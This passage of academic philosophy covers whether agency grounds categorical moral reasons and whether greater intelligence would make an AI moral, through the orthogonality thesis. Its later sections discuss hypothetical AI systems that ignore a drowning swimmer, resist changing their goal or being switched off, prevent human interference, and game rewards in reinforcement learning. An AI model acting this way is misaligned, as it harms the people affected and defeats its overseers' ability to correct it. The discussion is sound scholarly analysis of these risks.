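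Street takes the standards for this scrutiny from what it is to make such judgments. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but has not realised that she will have to fly. Street holds that she has already implicitly judged that she has reason to take the necessary means, whatever they are, so by her own lights she has a reason to fly. If she knew that flying was the only way and still denied that she had any reason to fly, Street would say that she had not really made the judgment about Rome. On this view, the instrumental principle is a conceptual truth about valuing.

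On this view, Anna can still go wrong if she judges that she has reason to leave but does not act on that judgment. But *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* points out an odd result of being so strict about judgments. Suppose you judge that you ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad and not the soup, knowing that you cannot have both. By Street's standards, neither is a genuine judgment, so neither gives you a reason. You also judge that you ought to have some lunch, but neither dish is a *necessary* means to that. So you seem to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are cheap and nourishing. The paper suggests that Korsgaard's view may have the same problem, although she allows that one can will an end badly, which may help her.

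A more familiar complaint is that Street's view gives some people reasons they should not have. The standard example, from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula with perfectly coherent values who values torturing people for fun. He is not mistaken about what torture is like, he neglects no means to his ends, and his cruelty doesn't conflict with anything else he cares about. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people. He has no reason to pull a drowning child out of the water, even if it required no sacrifice, unless something else he values gives him one. Street accepts this. The rest of us may have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from our values, and he makes no mistake by his own standards when he ignores them.

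Kantians say that anyone who is an agent must value humanity, so even this Caligula is going wrong. Street asks what "must" means here. It could mean that every agent has a reason to value humanity, whatever she already values. But that would be a normative fact independent of anyone's point of view, a kind of fact Kantian constructivists say they don't need. Or it could mean that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity, just as nobody counts as a parent without having a child. But a childless man does not have a reason to have a child merely because he would otherwise not be a parent. Likewise, someone who takes nothing to be a reason is not an agent, so he isn't breaking a rule of agency.

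### Means that every end requires

Kantians have since used Street's own view of the instrumental principle against her. She thinks the principle is a conceptual truth and also that it gives people reasons. So a claim about what agency involves can be conceptual and still give an agent reasons, as long as she considers it from her own point of view as someone with ends. The Kantians add that some means are necessary for pursuing any end. A person has to be alive to play chess, to start a family, or even to commit suicide. If we have reason to take the necessary means to our ends, then we all have reason to secure the means of acting at all, whatever our ends are, and these reasons would be both instrumental and categorical.

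Street then seems to face a dilemma of her own. If she denies that the instrumental principle has normative force, she undermines her own theory as well as the Kantian one. If she accepts that it does, she loses her ground for rejecting Kantian constructivism.

Street would indeed lose a lot by taking the first option. She could no longer say that the woman bound for Rome has overlooked a reason to fly, and she would have little left of the scrutiny she uses to distinguish real reasons from apparent ones. Her view would come close to what Williams called the sub-Humean model, on which any desire supplies a reason and people cannot be mistaken about their reasons. Humeans such as Finlay, who explain each reason separately by the desire behind it, do not need an authoritative principle, but Street does, because on her view a reason just is what an agent's other judgments support.

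But the second option is easier to accept than the Kantians suggest. Street can agree that everyone with ends has a reason to stay alive, because in each case the reason comes from the agent's own ends. This reason resembles those that, according to Schroeder, any desire at all would support. Admittedly, Anna can escape having to leave by giving up her aim of catching the train, whereas nobody can give up every end and still be an agent. But the fact that agents cannot escape the reason to stay alive does not make it a moral reason.

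The reason is also very limited. The man who wants to kill himself has reason to stay alive only until he has done it. Kantians can try to add freedom to the list of necessary means, or even a system of law under which nobody is subject to another person's will. But prisoners and slaves pursue ends every day, so this kind of freedom is useful for most ends but not necessary for all of them. However long the list becomes, each agent's reason concerns his own life and freedom. Caligula has reason to look after his health and hold on to his power, even though this is likely to be bad for his subjects.

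So the reply shows that Street moves too quickly from "merely conceptual" to "gives nobody a reason", but not that she has to become a Kantian. That would require showing that an agent must care about *other people's* agency, and the Kantians who press the dilemma grant that this takes a further argument.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's best-known attempt to supply the argument is in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It runs roughly as follows:

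1. Human beings can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, a person needs a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being a mother or a teacher.
3. She can give up any particular identity, but without some identity or other she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs an identity because she is a reflective being, and this is what Korsgaard means by her humanity.
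5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her humanity.

In Anna's case, getting home matters because she is a mother, and being a mother matters because she has to live under *some* description that gives her reasons. Korsgaard presents this as a new version of Kant's argument that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important.

The "therefore" relies on an extra premise, that whatever makes our ends valuable must itself be valuable. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value in Light of Sangiovanni*, collects several objections to it. Andrea Sangiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that valuing something consists in endorsing it on reflection, but denies that it follows that reflective endorsement is valuable, because an account of what valuing is does not explain what makes anything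 good. Rae Langton observes that people who paint things blue need not be blue themselves, and that chicken manure can produce good roses. We should not generally expect the source of something good to be good itself, so we need a reason to expect it in this case.

Erkan accepts the point about painters and tries to rebuild Korsgaard's view without the premise. The proposal appeals to the abilities we use in choosing for ourselves, such as forming long-term projects and changing our concerns in response to valuable features of the world. These abilities may well explain what is good about autonomy. But if the world has valuable features that our concerns can respond to, then our choices are not the source of all value, and a Humean will ask where those features come from.

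Korsgaard's own work contains a better defence. An agent need not consciously ascribe value to herself, but she has to treat her own choices as having authority over her, since she could not otherwise take them as settling what to do. Langton's examples do not affect this defence, because manure makes no decisions about roses. Beyleveld partly agrees with it. But a person has the power of choice whenever she sets herself any end, even the end of dying. She can respect that power without valuing her continued existence for its own sake, and apparently without valuing anybody else's. Caligula certainly treats his own choices as authoritative. Paul Guyer raises the same difficulty when he asks why someone whose choices create value should create it only in ways that leave room for other people's choices. He thinks Korsgaard can answer only by using an idea of rational agency that is already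 moral. Guyer himself avoids the problem by treating freedom as valuable from the start, which means giving up the attempt to derive its value from agency.

The second stage of Korsgaard's argument deals with other people. She holds that reasons are public by nature, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language only one person could understand. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it, as well as dislike it, and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come from your being human, so you must admit that the stranger's humanity puts you under the same obligation.

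Beyleveld answers that hearing the stranger's cries as words shows only that you recognise another human being, not that human beings have a claim on you. Caligula understands his victims perfectly well, and that may be why he enjoys tormenting them. He also need not think that a man who tortured *him* would be violating an obligation, since he might just want the man dead.

In her more recent account of Kant, Korsgaard holds that two norms are constitutive of action. By following the instrumental principle we make our actions effective, and by acting on principles we have chosen ourselves we make the effects our own. She says Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to take as laws for ourselves are those we would take as laws for anyone in our circumstances. A Humean can accept both norms without accepting this further claim.

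### From needing freedom to granting it

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to reach other people through what an agent needs in order to act. Beyleveld, who defends the argument, sets it out with two agents, Albert and Brenda:

1. Albert does something in order to achieve an end, so he values the end enough to act.
2. As an agent, he has to accept the instrumental principle.
3. Some conditions are necessary for acting at all, or for having any general chance of success. They include life, health, freedom of action and accurate information. So Albert has to accept that he ought to defend his having them, unless he is willing to suffer damage to his ability to act.
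4. He cannot defend them if Brenda takes them away. So he has to hold that she ought not to do so against his will, which is to claim a right to them.
5. He has to claim this right simply because he is an agent. Brenda is an agent too, so he has to grant her the same right.

The third step allows for conditions that merely improve an agent's chances of success, so the argument does not require the claim that prisoners cannot act. It does require another premise, that someone who must defend the conditions of his own agency must also claim them from others as a right.

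Williams accepted the fifth step, since if being an agent is enough to give Albert a right, it is enough to give Brenda one. He objected to the fourth because Albert's need for freedom gives Albert a reason to oppose interference, but his needs are not automatically reasons for Brenda to do anything. Albert could refuse to make any claims about rights. A chess player, for example, has good reason to protect her queen, but she does not think that her opponent ought not to take it. To be consistent, she only has to grant that her opponent has equally good reason to protect his.

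Beyleveld replies that Williams attacked a simpler argument than Gewirth's. In the simpler argument, Albert defends his freedom only because it serves his purposes, which need not interest Brenda. In Gewirth's, Albert has to defend it because he would otherwise fail to understand what it is to be an agent, and agency is the same in Brenda as in him. Beyleveld argues that Albert therefore has to treat as his own every commitment that agents must have simply because they are agents, including Brenda's commitment to defending her freedom.

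This makes the ground of the requirement general, but a general requirement can still direct each person to look after herself. "Every agent ought to defend her own freedom" treats Albert and Brenda alike and applies to each just because they are agents. Albert can accept it, think Brenda foolish if she fails to defend herself, and still attack her. Beyleveld points out that Albert cannot think of himself as the particular agent he is without also thinking of himself as one agent among others. That seems right, but a chess player also knows that she is one player among others, and she can still try to beat them.

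Beyleveld also argues that if agency gives Albert's will authority over his own person, then Albert has to recognise that Brenda's will has authority over hers. If "authority" means that Brenda's will settles which interference *she* has reason to resist, Albert can agree and remain a threat to her. If it means that Albert has to respect her decisions, then the argument assumes the duty it was supposed to establish.

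### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith starts from what it is to be a *good* agent. We can often judge a thing by the standards of its kind, as we judge a toaster by how well it makes toast. Smith takes an agent to be something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both capacities to the full and exercises them. He then explains a person's reasons by what an ideal version of her would want her to do. So far this sounds Humean, since ideal versions of different people might want very different things.

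But Smith argues that all ideal agents share certain desires, because the two capacities can conflict. Suppose a father badly wants to believe that his missing son is safe. He could satisfy that desire by ignoring the evidence, but his knowledge of the world would suffer. To reliably resist such temptations, Smith thinks, an ideal agent must want not to interfere with her own exercise of her capacities. Since she also depends on having these capacities later, she must want to help ensure that she keeps them. Smith extends these desires to agents in general, so that an ideal agent also wants to help others have these capacities and not to interfere with their exercise of them. If Smith is right, Gibbard's Caligula is coherent in a sense but is not an ideal agent, and he has reasons to leave people alone whether or not he cares about them.

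One can question the first part of this argument. Perhaps an ideal agent never engages in wishful thinking and needs no desire to avoid it, just as someone with perfect balance can walk along a wall without wanting not to fall. Smith defends it by arguing that ideal capacities have to be robust. On his view, an agent who reasons well only because nothing has tempted her to do otherwise is lucky, and she needs something that would keep her reasoning well whatever else she wanted. That is plausible, but it is less clear that this safeguard has to be a desire.

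Extending the argument to other people requires the stronger premise that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care about her own future capacities but not about anyone else's. One objection is that Anna's plans depend on her future self in a way that they do not depend on most strangers. If she loses her mind on the way to the station, she will not get home, but a stranger in another city could lose his without affecting her plans. Smith can reply that both have capacities that her present actions might protect or damage, and ask why it should matter which of them is her. But Sidgwick's comparison between prudence and morality suggests that, if the two cases are alike, one could just as well conclude that an ideal agent need not care about either, beyond what her present ends require. To rule this out, Smith needs a reason to think that ideal agents are impartial, and nothing in the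 capacity to know the world or to realise one's desires seems to provide it.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's 2006 objection applies to all three arguments even if they succeed in showing what agency involves. He imagines someone who accepts that he cannot count as an agent without, say, valuing humanity, but who is happy to be a "shmagent" instead and asks why he should care about being an agent. A shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature the philosopher says is essential to agency. Unlike Street, who is content to derive reasons from an agent's point of view, Enoch thinks that the features of agency cannot have authority over us unless we have a reason to be agents.

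The usual reply is that nobody can take up the offer, because asking what one has reason to be is already deliberating, and only agents deliberate. Korsgaard uses an example to show how hard it is to step outside agency. Suppose you know that a device in your brain is controlling your thoughts today. You decide to work this morning, then realise that the device made you decide this. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that the device must have produced that decision too. Trying to outguess the device will never help you decide, so you have to ignore it and make up your mind as if you were free.

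Enoch grants that agency may be inescapable in this way. But someone who cannot leave a game can still play it half-heartedly and without accepting its aims as his own. He lacks a reason to accept them, and being stuck in the game does not give him one.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies instead that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man may have had no good reason to become a father, but now that he is one, he has reason to look after his children. This seems to show that Enoch's demand is too strong as a general rule. It doesn't show that agency gives us authoritative reasons, and the father example already relies on a norm about what parents owe their children.

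If Enoch's question is a good one, it also applies to the instrumental principle. Anna might say that she does not *intend* to catch the train but "shmintends" to. Shmintending is just like intending, except that it does not commit her to the means. Why should she have intentions rather than shmintentions? If constitutive explanations need a prior reason to be an agent, then Street's explanation of the instrumental principle needs one as much as Korsgaard's explanation of morality does. The principle might still survive, since a critic of constitutive explanations can regard it as a brute norm, as Beardman does.

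However, we can tell Anna that shmintending to catch trains will not get her home, where she wants to go. As Dreier's regress showed, this reply would not move someone who never connected means with ends, but Anna usually does, and so do nearly all the people who might raise the question. We have no similar reply to Caligula, who can do without valuing humanity and lose nothing he cares about. He deliberates, makes plans and carries them out. If a Kantian tells him that he is not fully an agent because he does not value humanity, he can concede the term "agent" and carry on as before.

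Kant himself thought that a supremely rational being could work out how to satisfy its inclinations as fully as possible and never suspect that there is a moral law. He describes such a being in a footnote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, which Korsgaard discusses. To show that such a being is impossible, Korsgaard would have to supply the missing step from choosing one's own principles to choosing principles for everyone.

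## Whether greater intelligence would bring moral constraints

Kant describes a supremely rational being that serves its inclinations perfectly and never suspects that there is a moral law. Philosophers who worry about AI ask us to imagine something similar, a superintelligence that is far more capable than any human being at nearly every intellectual task but does not care about people at all. If such a system is possible, we cannot rely on its intelligence to protect us. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover that it ought not to harm people, and would act accordingly. The dispute over categorical requirements bears on this reply, but settles less of it than one might expect.

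### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point. An agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or only to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

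Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. An intelligent agent in this sense is good at doing what the instrumental principle requires. Bostrom doesn't need to say whether the principle has any authority, because an agent can find the means to its ends and take them whether or not it *ought* to.

As Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out, the thesis is descriptive, not normative. It concerns which kinds of agent are possible, not what they have reason to do, so it is independent of the Humean view of reasons. Someone who thinks that every agent has a reason to help a drowning swimmer can still believe that a very intelligent system might never do so. And a Humean could reject the thesis if she thought that, as a matter of psychology, all very intelligent minds end up wanting the same things.

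Bostrom discusses Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume is right, a system could learn any number of facts, including moral ones, without acquiring a new motive. That would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A system might have a standing desire strong enough to override the motivation those beliefs supply. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, yet still pursues a goal effectively.

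Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from richer notions of rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks he is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, since the man may still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, but a system could lack the faculties this requires and still plan impeccably. So even a successful argument that every fully rational agent is moral would not show that every intelligent agent is moral.

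### Armstrong on efficiency

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and prefers "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

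He admits that the thesis is false if we take it literally, because some goals concern the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He excludes these, along with goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. It does not imply that an agent could switch freely between goals.

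Armstrong defends this by spelling out what someone who denies it would have to believe. They would have to believe that there is a goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have, and that a society determined to build such an algorithm would be bound to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. They would also have to believe that it is impossible to build an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. This is because an oracle could be connected to a system of merely human ability whose only goal was to make paperclips. That system would use the oracle to find which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and then take that option. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with paperclips as its goal.

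Yudkowsky gives a simpler example in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many of them.

Someone who believes that superintelligent systems must be moral could say that an oracle would refuse to answer once it saw what its answers were for. That would mean nothing could be very good at predicting the consequences of actions without also caring about them, which is hard to believe. Armstrong's argument is a much weaker guide to the systems people will actually build. He says that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

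### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Their target is an argument that relies on it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

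They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The claim about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon doubt that we can repair the argument by using one sense throughout. If we mean general intelligence, humans can reflect on their goals, ethically as well as practically, and sometimes revise them, so we would expect a system that greatly exceeds us to be able to do so too. If we mean instrumental intelligence, programs already play Go far better than any human, but they are not dangerous because they deal only with the board. A dangerous version would have to consider more than the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller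 and Cannon ask why a system that could think this could not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters now and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so the comparison shows only that an intelligent agent can abandon a goal that no longer serves a further one. Nobody denies that, and it doesn't follow that the agent would abandon its final goal.

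Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could *consider* whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it need not *conclude* that it is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that for a system whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means better for winning at Go, and on that reading the claim that keeping promises is better is also false.

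This seems too quick, because the system could surely work out what *we* mean by "better". But Häggström also answers that if we mean, say, that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments, the system can agree and ask why it should care. Müller and Cannon foresee this sort of reply and say that it needs its own defence, since many philosophers have held that really knowing what is right provides some motivation to do it.

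### Three steps from a requirement to conduct

For a moral requirement to restrain a superintelligence by way of its intelligence, three separate claims have to be true:

1. There is a categorical requirement beyond the instrumental principle, and it is a moral one.
2. A very intelligent system would recognise this requirement.
3. Recognising it would change what the system does.

Häggström gives a similar list of conditions, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

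We can test the three claims on a system whose only end is to make as many paperclips as possible, and whose means and ends cohere perfectly. When it believes it can fill its warehouse only by ordering more wire, it intends to order more wire. It never intends two things it knows cannot both happen. It ranks any two outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, so its preferences are never circular, and a paperclip next year counts for as much as one today. Suppose a swimmer is drowning beside the factory. Sending the delivery boat to her would mean making forty fewer paperclips, and saving her would not lead to any more, so the system keeps the boat at the dock.

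Unlike Anna, this system already complies with the instrumental principle. It could also comply by giving up its goal of making paperclips, but the principle gives it no reason to switch.

#### Whether there is a moral requirement

The companions-in-guilt argument supports this step only by answering an objection. If it succeeds, a Humean cannot dismiss the requirement to send the boat merely because it would apply to the system whatever the system wanted. Arguments from agency to morality are meant to give positive support for the step. Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai has used one of them, Gewirth's, as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI.

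#### Whether the system would recognise it

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with mathematical ones. Humans, AIs and extraterrestrials would all reach the same result by a correct proof. If moral truths are real in the same way, Sekatskaya sees a "decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to agree about them. Sekatskaya does not think this is certain, since it remains an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. The comparison is weakest on the question of discovery, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but there is no agreed way to check a moral argument when people dispute its premises.

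The companions-in-guilt argument might lend a little support to the view that greater intelligence would bring moral constraints. If we can know by reflection that everyone ought to take the means to her ends or give up those ends, then it is not absurd that a system could know other categorical requirements by reflection. But the paperclip system's skill is no evidence that it recognises even the instrumental principle as a *requirement*, because it could take the means to its end without having any views about what it ought to do.

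The system will probably need to learn a lot about human morality. To stop people from interfering with its factory, it needs to know that they will be outraged about the swimmer. But it could know what people believe and how they are likely to react even if every moral judgment were false.

#### Whether recognising it would change anything

Suppose the system does come to see that it ought to send the boat. Sekatskaya stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't necessitate acting on it, since moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. Yet she also holds that a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would align itself with the objective moral values, whatever its designers wanted. If moral agents are free to do wrong, being one doesn't guarantee that the AI would align itself with those values.

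Anna's case supports the more cautious claim, since she may know what the instrumental principle requires of her and still stay at her desk. So even if the principle is a genuine requirement, recognising it does not guarantee that anyone will comply. A critic of the Humeans can hardly use the analogy with this principle to argue that recognising a moral requirement would be enough to change what a system does.

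Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes three abilities. Moral reasoning includes working out which principles to follow, moral intentionality is intending to do what those principles require, and moral reflection is examining and revising them. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it had all three. A system capable only of moral reasoning might give excellent moral advice without acting on it.

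Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that it is not. He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it morally ought to do and write the best papers in ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it usually has no motive to exchange that goal for a better one. In a short summary of the article, Dung compares the superintelligence to a football player who wants their team to win. If the player's goal changed, they might join the other team, which would make their current team less likely to win.

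Häggström considers how the paperclip system would decide whether to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips that would result. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a thousand by changing it, it will keep its goal. It would change its goal in exceptional cases, but only for the sake of the paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the system, and then every paperclip it comes across, unless the system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does.

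The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the system could not see that preserving ecosystems is better by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that, if it could, its goal must have been to make paperclips only until something worthier turned up. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent system can have a stable goal of simply making paperclips, which his opponent doubts.

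### Dung on moral internalism

Dung also considers a more direct argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Moral realists believe there are objective moral truths. If those truths are knowable, a superintelligence would presumably know them. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

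Both premises have many supporters. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and about 45 per cent favoured the opposing view, externalism. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so people may not often hold both premises. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, or that they provide a motive which other motives can override. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions, or its desire for paperclips might override its moral motive.

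Dung grants the strong form and still rejects the conclusion, because he takes internalism to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of ethics might argue brilliantly about right and wrong and be completely unmoved by any of it. A strong internalist will say that she does not sincerely judge that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she does not quite mean the moral words she uses or lacks some of the concepts. But the internalist can accept that she exists and is clever. Similarly, if a system said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

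The realist's problem is that "recognise" can mean two things. If recognising a moral requirement just means being able to say what morality demands and why, a superintelligence may well recognise it and act as it did before. If recognising it includes being moved by it, recognition will have some effect on what the system does, but we can no longer assume that intelligence leads to recognition.

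A realist might reply that anyone unmoved by the swimmer's danger has failed to understand something, and that a superintelligence would have no such gaps. But Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. To show that intelligence in this sense rules out indifference to the swimmer, the realist would have to show that indifference makes a system worse at these things. In our example, not caring about her would have to make the system worse at making paperclips.

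### Whether abilities depend on goals

Dung thinks that opponents of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Peter Railton proposes something close to this. He suggests that learning to respond appropriately to evidence and learning to respond appropriately to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other, drawing partly on research into cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it may be hard to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

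This would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible, so it is, strictly speaking, compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Dung answers that the hypothesis concerns moral abilities, not motives. But we would not normally say that someone who merely notes that a swimmer is in danger has responded appropriately, so this answer may not fully address Railton's point.

Human examples don't settle whether greater intelligence would bring moral constraints. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But Armstrong lists scientists who did great evil, including Shirō Ishii and Ted Kaczynski. Bostrom warns against generalising from people at all, because he thinks even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have very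 similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds.

Dung finds better evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much as it can of a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to excel at collecting more or less any reward, including a silly one. Systems that play video games often learn to earn points by a trick, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game as intended. In these cases skill and goal seem to vary independently. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems from an equally wide range of rewards, and whether the point extends to other training methods.

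*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip-maximiser scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a good reason not to expect a paperclip maximiser, but it does not refute the claim that one is possible.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares the decisions of language models with those of fictional machines, and finds that the models agree closely with humans and much less with the machines. In an analysis of 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction, the most common reason for a machine's bad decision was that it had misinterpreted its instructions. The paper concludes that a system that makes such trivial mistakes is unlikely to be broadly powerful, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore in doubt. But the paperclip system may understand exactly what its designers wanted and still make paperclips.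 Also, as Dung notes, developers train language models on human feedback, so the models' agreement with us may owe more to training than to intelligence.

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) warns against the unspoken assumption that better performance makes an AI system more moral.

### What a moral superintelligence might do

Even a superintelligence that discovered moral truths and acted on them might not be safe for us. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog suggests that discovering a cosmic purpose might transform the desires of every rational agent, and that artificial agents might change far more than humans because they can reprogram themselves. The post describes it only as "tempting" to conclude that they would therefore be friendly to us.

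Häggström recalls Bostrom's case in which the true morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would have strong reasons to rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested converting almost all of the accessible universe but setting aside the Milky Way for us. Dung thinks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.
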